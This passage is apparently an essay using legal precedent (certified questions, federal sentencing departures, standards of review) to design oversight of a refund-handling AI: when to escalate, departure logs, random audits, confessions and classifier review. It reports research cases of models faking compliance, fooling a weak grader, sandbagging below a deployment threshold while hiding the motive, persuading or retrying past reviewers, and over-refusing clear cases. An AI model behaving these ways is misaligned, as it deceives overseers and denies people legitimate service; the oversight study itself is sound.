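Some critics think courts ask too readily. In a 1995 survey of judges, some worried that certification would frustrate the parties and burden state courts that were already busy. Ripple and Gallagher reply that states have not opted out in large numbers, and have instead widened the list of courts that may ask. *Against Certification* argues that federal courts treat state law as foreign when they send every open question back to the states, and that they would show it more respect by interpreting it themselves. Similarly, an AI's worked examples exist so that it can handle cases nobody has ruled on, and they would be pointless if it referred every such case.

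The answer also affects people outside the case. *Epilogue*, a commentary on recent reforms of the CJEU, argues that references to the court began as help for one national court and have increasingly become a way of making law for everyone. If the shop's policy team answers one customer's question about removed modes, the answer will help or hurt every later customer whose game loses a mode, so the team should know that it is writing a rule.

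### Referring unclear statutes to Congress

Courts that answer certified questions interpret the law with final authority, but they usually didn't write it. *Certifying Questions to Congress* (Frost, 2007) proposes that when no method of interpretation can settle the meaning of a federal statute, the court should suspend the case and refer the question to Congress, which wrote the statute. Congress could reply only by amending the statute in the ordinary way, with the approval of both houses and presentation to the president. The court would then apply the amended law to the case. If Congress did nothing, the court would decide the case as it does now.

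Frost argues that Congress already does this informally when it notices that courts are confused and amends the statute, often with the stated aim of affecting pending cases. She also argues that judges who ask Congress and get no reply have more freedom to fill the gap and are harder to accuse of activism.

This is the closest legal parallel to an AI's question, because the shop's policy team can say both what the policy means and what it should say from now on. The proposal faces several objections, which don't apply equally to the AI. One is delay. If a court waits a year for Congress and hears nothing, the parties have lost that year. A policy team can reply in an afternoon, so delay matters less for a shop. Another is that silence is ambiguous, because Congress might agree with one reading, be deadlocked, or never have noticed the question. A shop can avoid this by setting a deadline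 and stating in advance what the AI should do if the team hasn't replied by then.

Being fair to the people already involved is harder. The members of Congress who reply may not be those who passed the statute, and their amendment would be a new law applied to someone who acted under the old one. They would also know whose case depended on it. The shop's team has the same conflict of interest, since it would learn of the question just as the shop was about to lose money. If the team answers that removed modes never justify a refund, it may be explaining what the policy always meant or adding a new restriction. The customer bought the game under the policy as published, so the shop should apply a new restriction only to later purchases. The team can help by marking each answer as an interpretation or a change.

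### An AI's question to its guidance authors

Before asking, the AI should look for facts that would make the question unnecessary. If the play log shows that the customer played all 3 hours after the update, the case for a refund looks much weaker, and the team may not need to rule on removed modes. If the AI still needs to ask, it can leave out the customer's name, their tone and their unverified claim that they bought the game for that mode. Its message might read as follows.

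> The policy leaves refunds after 2 hours of play to discretion. An update has removed a mode that we advertised. May we refund customers who played for more than 2 hours before the update? The three stored denials don't mention a removed mode. We could (a) refund these customers in full, (b) offer them only store credit, or (c) refuse. I would choose (a), because they can no longer use part of what they paid for.

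The team can answer this question with one letter, and the answer will also apply to other customers. If the AI instead asked "should I refund this customer?", the team would have to make the whole decision, and the AI would learn nothing about the next case.

While the customer waits, the AI could record that the request arrived on day 9, so that the delay doesn't count against them, and tell them when to expect a decision. That leaves both outcomes open. If it has to choose, it should usually prefer the action that is easier to undo. The shop can pay a refund it first denied more easily than it can recover one it paid by mistake. But the AI should tell the customer that the denial is provisional, since otherwise they may give up or dispute the charge with their bank. If the deadline passes without an answer, the AI should decide on its own best reading, as Frost's court would, and log the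 case as a departure if it pays the refund.

The answer also has to come through a channel that the customer can't write to. If the AI accepted "your policy team already approved this" from the person asking for the money, it would have no safeguard.

### When to ask

Asking is worthwhile when it is expected to save more than it costs. Let *p* be the chance that the answer would change the AI's response, *L* the loss avoided if it did, *T* the cost of the reviewer's time and *D* the cost of the delay. The AI should ask when

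*p* × *L* > *T* + *D*.

Suppose the game cost $30 and a wrong decision in either direction loses that amount. If the policy team's answers to similar questions have changed the AI's response 30% of the time, asking saves an expected 0.3 × $30 = $9. If the reviewer needs 10 minutes at $48 an hour ($8), and a day's wait costs $4 in annoyance and follow-up messages, asking costs $12. That is more than it saves, so for one customer the AI should decide by itself.

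The AI should ask, however, when many customers have the same problem. If the update affects 200 of them, one answer saves an expected $1,800, while asking costs $8 for the reviewer plus at most $800 if all 200 have to wait. A question about what a rule means is often worth asking even when no single request would justify it, because the answer can be reused.

Now suppose a school bought 500 copies for a tournament built around the missing mode, and students have played half of them for more than 2 hours. The policy already guarantees refunds for the other half, so the AI can pay that $7,500 at once. The remaining $7,500 depends on the unclear policy, and asking saves an expected $2,250. Two hours of a reviewer's time cost $96, and a day's delay might cost the school $100, so the AI should clearly ask. But if the answer would take a week and the school would lose a $3,000 deposit on a hall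 in the meantime, the delay would cost more than asking saves. The immediate payment might give the school enough money to keep the hall, and good provisional actions often reduce the cost of waiting in this way.

These numbers are invented, and *p* is the hardest to estimate. An AI that is wrongly confident in its own reading will set *p* close to zero and never ask. Estimating *p* from records of how often earlier answers changed the response is safer than letting the model supply it. The rule also works poorly where no one can agree on a value for *L*, such as a request where a wrong answer could injure someone. For those requests, the guidance authors would do better to list the subjects on which the AI must always ask.

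### Do language models ask?

AI companies tell their models to ask in some circumstances. OpenAI's Model Spec tells the model to weigh the downsides of a wrong assumption against those of asking for more input, which is close to the rule above. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says the model should generally raise concerns, seek clarification or decline rather than take drastic action on its own initiative. It also says Anthropic will look for ways for Claude to flag disagreement with the company. In ordinary use, though, a model's question goes to the user or to the business that deployed it, and while the user can explain what they want, they can't say what the people who wrote the guidance meant.

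Models often fail to notice that they lack something they need. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning When Not to Decide*, on unemployment insurance in Colorado, with access to the guidance the state uses to train its staff. People who handle unemployment claims constantly ask each other questions. A claims processor in California answered "I've only been here 17 years" when a researcher asked why he kept deferring to senior colleagues.

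Afane and colleagues wrote 250 questions and removed critical facts from 139 of them, so that the right response was to withhold a decision and say what was missing. They gave each system the relevant statutes and guidance, first with a plain prompt and then with detailed instructions that included withholding a decision when critical facts were missing. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

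| System | Clear cases, plain prompt | Clear cases, detailed instructions | Missing facts, plain prompt | Missing facts, detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84 | 90 | 8 | 44 |
| Gemini 3 | 90 | 88 | 15 | 65 |
| GPT 5.2 | 85 | 68 | 30 | 90 |

With the plain prompt, these three systems and Google's NotebookLM withheld a decision in an average of only 15% of the cases with missing facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 denied benefits in 68% of those cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact. These results somewhat overstate the problem, because the plain prompt called for a "clear determination" and did not include the option of declining to give one. Still, a business could easily write a prompt like that.

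The detailed instructions helped when facts were missing, but they also made GPT 5.2 too cautious on clear cases. How much that matters depends on how common unclear cases are. They made up more than half of this test, but suppose they were one in 20 requests at the shop. Out of 1,000 requests, GPT 5.2 would then handle about 30 more unclear cases correctly and about 160 more clear cases wrongly. It seems that most of those errors would come from withholding a decision it could have made. A policy team that received so many needless questions would soon stop reading them carefully.

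Afane and colleagues got a better balance by splitting the work among three model calls in a system called SPEC. The first lists what the law requires, the second marks which requirements the stated facts satisfy, and the third reviews both results and can overturn them. The system decides only if no critical gap remains. Running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was right in 89% of both clear and unclear cases. Without the separate reviewer, its accuracy on missing facts fell to 70%.

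A model that notices missing information may also fail to ask a good question about it. Afane and colleagues cite QuestBench, which tests models on logic and maths problems that each lack one piece of information. Models chose the right clarifying question only 40–50% of the time, even when they could solve the complete problem. In MediQ, a simulation of medical consultations, models performed 11% worse when prompted to ask follow-up questions than when they diagnosed immediately.

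These tests all concern missing facts, whereas a certified question concerns an unclear rule. An unclear rule may be harder to detect, because nothing is visibly missing. The shop's AI has a policy and three denials, which together look like an answer. Newer models have also replaced the ones that Afane and colleagues tested, and they may do better. Until someone measures how often models detect unclear rules, the shop would be wise to decide for itself when the AI must ask. With the figures above, asking about a single request is worth the cost once more than $40 is at stake, so the shop could require a question whenever a larger refund depends on a distinction that the policy doesn't settle.

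## Logging departures and auditing the log

Asking the policy team about a refund for a single $30 game costs more than it saves, so the shop's AI will decide most refund requests alone. When it departs from the stored denials, people can check the decision only afterwards, and they need a log to do that.

A log also lets reviewers see patterns that aren't visible in any single case. Suppose 200 customers complain about the removed mode and the AI refunds 60 of them. A reviewer who read just one of those 60 conversations would probably approve the refund. Only someone who compared all 200 would notice that the AI had refused 140 people with the same complaint, or that most of the 60 had threatened to post a bad review.

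The U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes sentencing guidelines for federal judges, recently found such a pattern in its own records. The guidelines measure the seriousness of an offence in levels, and more levels mean a longer sentence. In *Sentencing Guidelines for United States Courts* (2025), the Commission explained that some courts added 5 levels when a robber pointed a gun at a victim, and others added 6. Appeals courts also split five to five over whether to add another 2 levels for physically restraining the victim. The same act therefore added anything from 5 to 8 levels. Even a careful judge could hardly have noticed this from one courtroom, but the Commission collects records from every federal district, and it rewrote the provision.

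### What a log entry must contain

When an AI claims a distinction, it already states which examples it is setting aside, what the difference is, the evidence for it, why it matters and how it proposes to respond. A log entry needs more, because someone may read it months later, after the policy and the model have both changed. The refund entry might add these fields.

| Field | Refund entry | Why a reviewer needs it |
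|---|---|---|
| Version of the guidance | Refund policy and example store as of March 3 | To judge the decision by the rules in force that day |
| Model and examples retrieved | Model version; the three denials | To tell whether the AI set an example aside or never saw it |
| Who raised the difference | The customer; the AI then confirmed it in the update notes | To notice when users keep supplying the same difference |
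| Response given | $30 refund, paid on day 9 | To check that the AI did what it proposed |
| Outcome | No further refund request in 90 days | To learn whether the decision worked out |
| Later review | Upheld on April 2, because the shop had advertised the mode | To tell approved departures from unexamined ones |

If the entry omits the version, a reviewer who reads it after a policy change could mistake an ordinary decision for a departure, or the reverse. The shop's software should fill in the version, the retrieved examples and the payment, since it already has this information and the AI could get it wrong. The AI then has to supply only how the request differs from the examples and why that matters.

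The review field should stay visibly empty until someone has reviewed the case. Otherwise the AI could later retrieve its own unreviewed refund and treat it as a guiding example.

### Departures from the federal sentencing guidelines

The fullest human precedent for such a log is the sentencing system that produced the robbery data, whose guidelines took effect in 1987. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* describes how a judge determines the offence level, from 1 to 43, and one of six criminal history categories, then uses a grid to find the range of months for a typical case. Until 2005 the range was binding. A judge could depart from it only for a circumstance that the Sentencing Commission had not adequately considered, and had to state the reason. The court then reported the sentence to the Commission, which could amend the guidelines.

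The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Downward Departures from the Federal Sentencing Guidelines* (2003), a report to Congress, calls departures important feedback. If judges often depart for the same kind of offence, the guideline may not account for something that keeps happening. A departure resembles an AI's claim that a request differs from its guiding examples, because the judge accepts the guideline but holds that this case lies outside its "heartland", the typical cases it was written for.

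Someone still has to decide how closely to check that claim. In *Koon v. United States* (1996), an appeals court had rejected a trial judge's reasons for giving lower sentences to two police officers convicted over the beating of Rodney King. The U.S. Supreme Court found that the appeals court was wrong to reject some of those reasons. It held that appeals courts should overturn a departure only for abuse of discretion, because whether a case is unusual depends largely on how it compares with other cases, and trial judges see far more of them.

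Whoever can search the log can better judge what is typical, and that may well be the reviewer rather than the AI. The AI handles more refund requests than any reviewer, so it could argue for deference on the same grounds as a judge, but unlike a judge, it may remember nothing of its earlier conversations.

The share of sentences within the range fell steadily in the years before and after *Koon*. The table gives percentages of federal sentences, and its 2025 column comes from the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range*.

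| Sentence | 1991 | 2001 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the guideline range | 80.6 | 63.9 | 51.5 |
| Downward departure for helping prosecutors | 11.9 | 17.4 | 8.2 |
| Other downward departure | 5.8 | 18.1 | 8.8 |
| Upward departure | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Variance (possible only since 2005) | – | – | 31.2 |

The rise to 18.1% in the third row alarmed members of Congress. But the Commission's records show that departures were much more common in the districts along the Mexican border, which had a very large number of immigration cases. Judges there departed in 38.2% of cases in 2001, compared with 10.4% in the rest of the country. The Commission also estimated that the government had initiated about 40% of these departures, often through "fast track" programmes that reward a quick guilty plea. Even so, the rate outside the border districts had nearly doubled in ten years.

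The 40% is an estimate because the form judges filled in had no field for who had proposed the departure. A committee of judges complained at the time that the category "other downward departures" would lead people to blame judges for decisions that prosecutors had made. According to a later note by the U.S. Sentencing Commission, a revised form issued in December 2003 added the field. A refund log needs a similar field from the start, showing whether the customer or the AI first raised a difference. Without it, nobody can tell a lenient AI from one that persistent customers have learned to persuade.

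### From the PROTECT Act to the end of departures

Congress responded in April 2003 with the PROTECT Act, a law mainly about crimes against children that also tightened sentencing in general. It required the Commission to make departures substantially rarer. Judges had to give specific reasons in writing, and the chief judge of each district had to see that the Commission received the documents within 30 days. The Commission had to tell Congress every year which districts had failed to report properly. Appeals courts had to review departures afresh, without the deference that *Koon* required.

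Under another provision of the Act, if an appeals court sent a case back, the trial judge could depart again only on a ground that was in the original written statement and that the appeals court had accepted. A similar rule would suit an AI's log well. Reviewers would assess only the difference the AI recorded when it paid the refund, not a better one it gives when challenged.

The Act also let congressional committees request the underlying court records. Judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers worried that sensitive documents would become public, and the Department of Justice warned that this could endanger defendants who had cooperated with the police. A log of customers' conversations poses a milder version of this risk. Reviewers rarely need a customer's name to judge a distinction, so the shop can store names separately.

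In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that binding guidelines violated defendants' right to a jury trial, and it made them advisory. The provision on stricter, fresh review is no longer in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The PROTECT (Amber Alert) Act and the Sentencing Guidelines*. Judges must still calculate the guideline range, but they may then impose a variance, a sentence outside that range based on the general aims of sentencing set by statute instead of the guidelines' own grounds for departure. Since *Kimbrough v. United States* (2007), judges may do so simply because they disagree with a guideline's policy.

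Variances gradually replaced departures. In fiscal year 2025, judges departed downward without the government's support in 1.4% of cases and varied downward without it in 17.2%. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025) cites this shift as the reason for removing departures as a separate step, effective November 1, 2025. The Federal Docket's *2025 U.S. Sentencing Guidelines Go Into Effect* explains that the old provisions are kept in an appendix for historical reference, except the one on helping prosecutors, which remains in the manual.

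A count of departures alone over these twenty years would have suggested that judges were returning to the guidelines. An AI's log could mislead in the same way if it had a second label, such as "goodwill payment", for refunds that the examples would deny. Those refunds should therefore count as departures too, whatever the AI calls them.

### How informative the reasons were

Before the PROTECT Act, the Commission often received useless reasons and sometimes received none. In fiscal year 2001, it received no statement of reasons for 70.7% of cases from the Central District of California, which includes Los Angeles, and 56.5% of cases from Utah. There were also 219 statements that recorded a downward departure but gave no reason for it.

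When judges did give a reason, it was often only a category. The Commission drew a 10% random sample of departures for each of six common reasons and looked for the facts behind them. In 120 cases, the judge wrote that the defendant's criminal history score overstated the seriousness of their record, but only 21 of those statements (17.5%) explained how. An underlying reason was on file for 30.3% of the 178 departures attributed to a plea agreement and 51.1% of the 223 attributed to "general mitigating circumstances".

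In 79.2% of the 120 criminal history cases, by contrast, the judge had recorded the lower category that should apply instead. Judges evidently found it easier to write down the result than the reason. The Commission also compared defendants who received this departure with other defendants, leaving out those with the lightest records, who weren't eligible. The two groups looked much the same on the measures it had. If anything, the defendants who received the departure had slightly worse records, with 23.3% in the highest category against 19.1% of the others. The judges may have noticed real differences that the data didn't capture, such as the age of an old conviction, but they rarely wrote them down, so nobody could check.

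The departures for diminished mental capacity had a different gap. All 27 files in that sample included the defendant's condition, and most of the conditions were severe, but the files rarely included an explanation of how the condition was connected to the crime. An AI leaves the same gap if it records only "the customer was polite" and not how that fact justified departing from its examples.

Later forms asked for more detail, and judges gave more reasons, though not always better ones. In *Why do Judges Depart?*, Kaiser and Spohn (2018) classified all 60,267 reasons that judges gave in 2013 for 16,421 sentences outside the range that the government had not sponsored, or nearly four reasons per case. They counted variances as departures. But judges cited the seriousness of the offence in 71% of the downward departures and 49% of the upward ones. Many had copied the words of the statute,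 such as "nature and circumstances of offense", which can support a lower sentence as easily as a higher one.

A reviewer can quickly test a log entry by asking whether the stated reason would fit the opposite decision equally well. "Considering all the circumstances of the purchase" fits a denial as well as a refund, while "The update removed a mode that we advertised" fits only a refund. Some of the judges' reasons would pass this test easily. For example, one judge gave a lower sentence partly because the defendant had found a handcuff key in the detention facility and handed it in.

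About 22% of the downward departures cited disparities between sentences or disagreement with the guidelines' policy, such as the much harsher treatment of crack than of powder cocaine. A judge who disagrees with the policy is objecting to the guideline, not claiming that the case is unusual. Courts now allow departures for either reason. An AI's log should record the two separately, because only an objection questions whether the example is right, which is a matter for the guidance authors.

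Kaiser and Spohn had no reason to think judges were untruthful, but they accept that judges may have left some reasons unstated. They also point out that judges explain only their departures, so the data don't include other judges' reasons for staying within the range.

Even good records may show a pattern without explaining it. *Federal Drug Offenses* (2003), a study by GAO, Congress's audit agency, compared regions after adjusting for differences in offences and offenders. The odds of a downward departure for reasons other than helping prosecutors were still more than 18 times as high in the Ninth Circuit, in the West, as in the Fourth, around Virginia and the Carolinas. GAO warned that this did not prove that any departure was unjustified, because nobody had data on everything that could affect a sentence. If the shop found that its AI paid twice as many refunds at weekends, it would have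 grounds to investigate, but the refunds might be justified if different customers write in then.

### Confessions

Judges sign their reasons, and the prosecution or defence can challenge those reasons on appeal. An AI that fills in its own log has no opposing party to challenge what it writes, and its training may have rewarded it for making doubtful answers look good. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experimental method for getting a more candid report.

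After the model answers, a system message asks it for a second output, the confession. In it, the model lists every explicit or implicit instruction the answer should have satisfied, states whether the answer satisfied each one, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, judging whether the list is complete, the analysis accurate and the uncertainties covered. This score does not affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats and admits it keeps whatever it gained by cheating and earns a further reward for the admission.

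In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote sentences of the wrong length and put "(12)" or "(18)" after each, as if it had counted. In its confession, it reported that it had failed to meet the requirement.

The model might also learn to deceive the judge that grades its confessions. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that the judge can be fallible as long as honesty is the easier way to earn the reward. They imagine a hard programming task that the model has a 10% chance of solving and a 50% chance of faking, so faking is the better strategy for the main answer. In the confession, a false denial might also succeed 50% of the time. An honest admission is the better choice if it convinces the judge more often than that, which is easier because the model knows how it cheated and can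 point to the evidence.

OpenAI tested this by training a model against a deliberately weak judge, which scored both the answers and the confessions. The tasks had word-count rules like the one for the letter, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the judge in its main answers, and the judge detected fewer and fewer failures. Over the same period the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly 100% of its failures. This is encouraging, but a wrong word count, once someone has pointed it out, is much easier to verify than a claim that a removed mode doesn't justify a refund.

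OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and gave it tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. OpenAI reports an average false-negative rate of 4.4% across the tests, which it defines as the probability that the model fails to comply and then doesn't confess. This is a share of all runs, so the share of failures that went unconfessed depends on how often the model failed. If it failed in half the runs, it left about 9% of its failures unconfessed. If it failed in only a tenth of them, it left 44%. An organization that wants to know how much its log misses needs the share of failures that went unreported.

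In the January 2026 follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, it became more likely to name the instruction it had broken instead of saying it was unsure. The exception was a test of sandbagging, in which the model learns that it won't be deployed if it scores above 50% and may deliberately answer badly. After training, it often admitted that its answers were wrong but not that it had been trying to stay below the threshold. An AI could similarly log every refund that departs from the examples and still leave out its real motive.

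Barak and colleagues also gave the confessions to a monitor, a second model that looks for signs of particular behaviour. In many cases the monitor did worse with the confessions than with the first model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, though in some cases the confessions helped. Barak and colleagues note that some of these tests don't suit confessions perfectly, because they measure whether a hint or bias influenced the answer, not whether the model did something wrong. But influence is often what matters with an unfounded distinction. If the AI paid because the customer threatened a bad review, and then cited the removed mode, the threat might not appear in a list of instructions met and missed.

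All this is early work. OpenAI used little computing power and data by its own standards, and it calls the method a proof of concept. Neither post tests the method on guiding examples.

### Mistakes made in good faith

According to OpenAI, almost all the failures that the model did not confess came from genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. This is a serious gap in confessions when an AI claims that a request differs from its guiding examples, because many of its unfounded claims will be sincere.

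Suppose the update only moved the mode to another menu, and the AI misread the notes. It believes the shop took away something it had advertised, so it pays the refund and honestly reports that it followed the policy. The argument for confessions doesn't help here, because it relies on a model that cheated on purpose knowing what it did and being able to prove it easily. This AI doesn't know it made a mistake, so rewarding honesty more strongly wouldn't change its report.

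The list of judgement calls could help with some of these cases if the AI is asked which stored examples it set aside, and because of what difference. It can answer that correctly even when its distinction is unfounded, and someone else can then read the update notes. Asking whether it broke any rule would work less well, because an AI that has made a mistake will assess itself wrongly. Every distinction would go into the log, including those the AI was sure about.

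This still misses departures where the AI never noticed that an example applied. Barak and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit when they write that a model might not confess to "questions we did not know to ask for". To find these departures, someone other than the AI has to look at responses it did not flag.

### Random audits

The Commission audited a sample of more than 600 departures, but the sample covered only departures that judges had reported. This limitation is acceptable because the guideline range and the sentence are both numbers. If a court has sent in its documents, anyone can see that a sentence of 40 months is below a range of 57 to 71, whatever the judge wrote. In fiscal year 2025, missing information prevented this comparison in only 626 of 66,662 cases.

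The shop can do something similar by using software to flag every refund where the closest examples are denials. This doesn't work for many AI systems. If the examples concern how much detail to give in medical advice, for instance, a departure doesn't show up in any number, so a person or another model has to read the response alongside the examples. That takes too long to do for every response, so an auditor reads a random sample.

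The sample has to come from all responses, including those with no claimed distinction. If the auditor read only the log, the AI could improve its results by logging less. The log would also omit the 140 customers whom the AI refused, because a denial follows the stored examples and needs no claim. Some of those denials may have been mistakes, since the AI had accepted the same complaint from 60 other people. The courts that scored robberies differently were not departing from the guidelines either, so a log of departures would never have revealed their disagreement.

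A fairly small sample can support a useful conclusion. Let *p* be the true share of responses that are unreported departures. If the auditor draws *n* responses at random, the chance that none of them is an unreported departure is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 1% of responses contained an unreported departure, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, and it would be lower still if the true rate were higher. So an auditor who finds none in 300 sampled responses can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of responses, which gives 3% for 100 responses and 0.1% for 3,000. A single unreported departure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

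With an upper limit of 1%, a shop that handles 20,000 requests a month could still have nearly 200 unreported departures in that month. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every departure. If the auditor notices only 80% of them, the limit rises to about 1.25%. The limit applies only to the period and the versions of the model and policy that were sampled, so the shop needs a new sample after it changes either one.

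If the audit finds unreported departures, the shop can estimate how complete its log is. Suppose the auditor reads 600 responses and finds 30 departures, of which the AI had logged 24. The log then contains about 80% of departures, so 800 entries in a month would imply roughly 1,000 departures. Because the estimate rests on only 30 cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. OpenAI's 4.4% doesn't measure this share, but a shop could estimate it for its own AI with or without confessions.

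Random sampling often misses rare, expensive mistakes. If only one request in 1,000 resembles the school's order of 500 copies, a sample of 300 will usually contain none. The shop should review all such orders, or sample them separately at a much higher rate. It should also choose the random sample after the AI has responded, so that the AI's responses can't depend on which conversations will be read.

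## Review by a classifier or a second model

A classifier or second model, used as a first reviewer, checks each claimed distinction as it arises and costs far less than a human reviewer. A random audit can estimate how many unfounded distinctions were accepted last month, but it can't stop a refund the AI is about to pay. No one seems to have published a reviewer specifically for claimed distinctions. The most similar systems check whether an AI's answer is dangerous or whether a user authorised an AI's next action.

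### What the reviewer sees

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally asked users to approve commands before it ran them. In its newer auto mode, a classifier makes most of those decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's comments or its tool results. Anthropic removed the comments so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed. The classifier did worse on a test of actions that exceeded the user's authorisation when it also read the comments and tool results. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when it read only the commands, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

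A reviewer of claimed distinctions has to see the claim at some point in order to check it, but it doesn't need the AI's arguments for it. The shop could give it the customer's messages, the three stored denials with their recorded reasons, the proposed refund and the AI's short statement of the difference, and leave out everything else the AI wrote. The reviewer also needs the update notes, which auto mode's classifier would never see because they reach the agent as a tool result. It should open the notes itself, because if the AI misread them, its summary will repeat the mistake.

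### What it decides, and when

The first reviewer can accept the claim, reject it or send it to a stronger model or a person. In auto mode, the agent receives the reason for a rejection and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over. The shop's reviewer might reply that the ban distinguishes only one of the three denials, and the AI could then point to the removed mode instead. The reviewer would also need to limit retries, because an AI that can keep proposing differences will eventually find one that passes.

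Review before the response prevents mistakes but makes the customer wait, while review afterwards can only correct them. The choice depends mainly on how easily the shop can undo the response. Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit the user's project without asking the classifier, because reading changes nothing and version control records the edits. The shop could review refunds before paying them, and wait until after a reply is sent to review departures that affect only its wording. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes an intermediate option, in which a classifier reads the answer in batches while the model is still writing it. This suits long answers better than payments.

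### How much the reviewer should defer

Courts call the answer to this question a standard of review. US appeals courts decide questions of law without deference to the trial judge. They overturn a finding of fact only for clear error, when they are firmly convinced the judge got it wrong. Many decisions apply a legal standard to particular facts. The Supreme Court held in *U.S. Bank v. Village at Lakeridge* (2018) that the standard of review for these decisions depends on whether the work is mainly legal or mainly factual.

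A single claimed distinction can raise all of these questions, and the courts' answers don't carry over neatly.

| Question | In the refund claim | Usual standard in court | Standard for a first reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Did the update remove the mode? | Deference | Fresh check, if the reviewer can open the same evidence |
| Relevance | Does a missing mode justify different treatment? | Varies, often deference | Own view, but send doubtful cases up |
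| Meaning | Does the policy's discretion cover lost features? | Fresh decision | Apply a recorded answer, or ask the guidance authors |

Appeals courts defer to trial judges on facts largely because the trial judge watched the witnesses, while the appeals court has only a transcript. The first reviewer can read exactly what the AI read, so this reason for deference mostly disappears. It remains only where the AI had evidence that the reviewer lacks, such as an unrecorded phone call.

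The reason for deference in *Koon* was that trial judges see more cases. On relevance, that reason favours a reviewer that can search the log. Having the reviewer decide relevance afresh is still risky when it makes more mistakes than the AI, which can easily happen, as the arithmetic below shows.

Questions of meaning are different because an appeals court has the authority to settle the law for everyone below it, while a second model has no such authority. If it reads the shop's policy differently from the first model, the shop still doesn't know which reading is right.

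### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose the AI claims 10,000 distinctions and 5% of them are unfounded. The reviewer catches 80% of the unfounded claims and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones.

| | Unfounded | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| Passed | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Only 400 of the 1,350 flags, or 30%, are correct. Sound claims outnumber unfounded ones by 19 to 1, so even a fairly low error rate on sound claims produces more false flags than there are unfounded claims.

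If the reviewer's verdict were final, review would more than double the number of mistakes. Without review, the shop acts on 500 unfounded claims. With review, it acts on only 100 of them but rejects 950 sound claims, making 1,050 mistakes in total. Final rejection is worthwhile only if acting on an unfounded claim is more than about 2.4 times as bad as rejecting a sound one (950 ÷ 400). For a $30 refund, the two mistakes are about equally bad, so a flag should lead to a second look rather than a denial. For an AI that gives medical advice, acting on an unfounded distinction could be hundreds of times worse than rejecting a sound one, so it would make sense to block every flagged response until someone had checked it.

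More generally, let *b* be the share of claims that are unfounded, *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of sound claims that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are correct is

*bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

With *b* at 5% and *c* at 80%, half of the flags would be correct if *f* fell to about 4%. A reviewer that flags a claim only when it is nearly sure the claim is unfounded would lower *f*, but it would also lower *c* because some unfounded claims are only slightly suspicious.

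The value of *b* changes as models improve. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* (2026) divided Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable requirements and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197. An auditing agent put models under pressure in long conversations, a separate search looked for failures in single replies, and a further step checked suspicious transcripts against the text. The violation rate on Anthropic's constitution fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6. On OpenAI's Model Spec, it fell from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2. The audit couldn't establish whether the declines came from training on the specifications, better training in general, or models recognising that they were being tested.

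A violation in such a test isn't the same as an unfounded distinction. But if unfounded distinctions also fell from 15% of claims to 2%, the share of the example reviewer's flags that were correct would fall from 59% to 14%, even though the reviewer hadn't changed. The shop should therefore measure that share again whenever it changes the AI.

### Cascades: the method

A cascade reduces false alarms without running a strong reviewer on every claim. A check that uses little compute handles the easy cases and passes the uncertain ones to a better model, which may pass the hardest to people. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to work from 2001 on detecting objects in images, where a simple first layer dismissed most candidates and more computation was used only on the ambiguous ones.

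*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) added a statistical guarantee for models that judge which of two answers to a prompt is better. Each model gives a verdict and a confidence score, and the verdict counts only if the score reaches a threshold. Otherwise a stronger model judges the pair. If even the strongest model's score is too low, no model decides the case.

To set the threshold for a judging model, Jung and colleagues use a calibration set, usually 500 cases in which they know which answer people preferred. They start with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and count how often the model disagreed with people on the cases that reach it. From this they calculate an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement, which allows for an unusually lucky sample. If the bound is no higher than the rate they will tolerate, α, they lower the threshold a little and test again. They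 stop at the last threshold that passes. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(model agrees with people | model decides) ≥ 1 − α.

For example, with α at 0.15 and δ at 0.1, a user can be 90% sure that the model agrees with people on at least 85% of the cases it decides.

This works with almost any confidence score, but a poor score leaves few cases above the threshold. A model's stated confidence tends to be too high. Jung and colleagues instead have the model judge the case up to five times, each time after showing it a few preferences from a different person. They then average the results, so confidence is low when these simulated people disagree. On one benchmark, this cut GPT-4's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, from 0.217 to 0.095.

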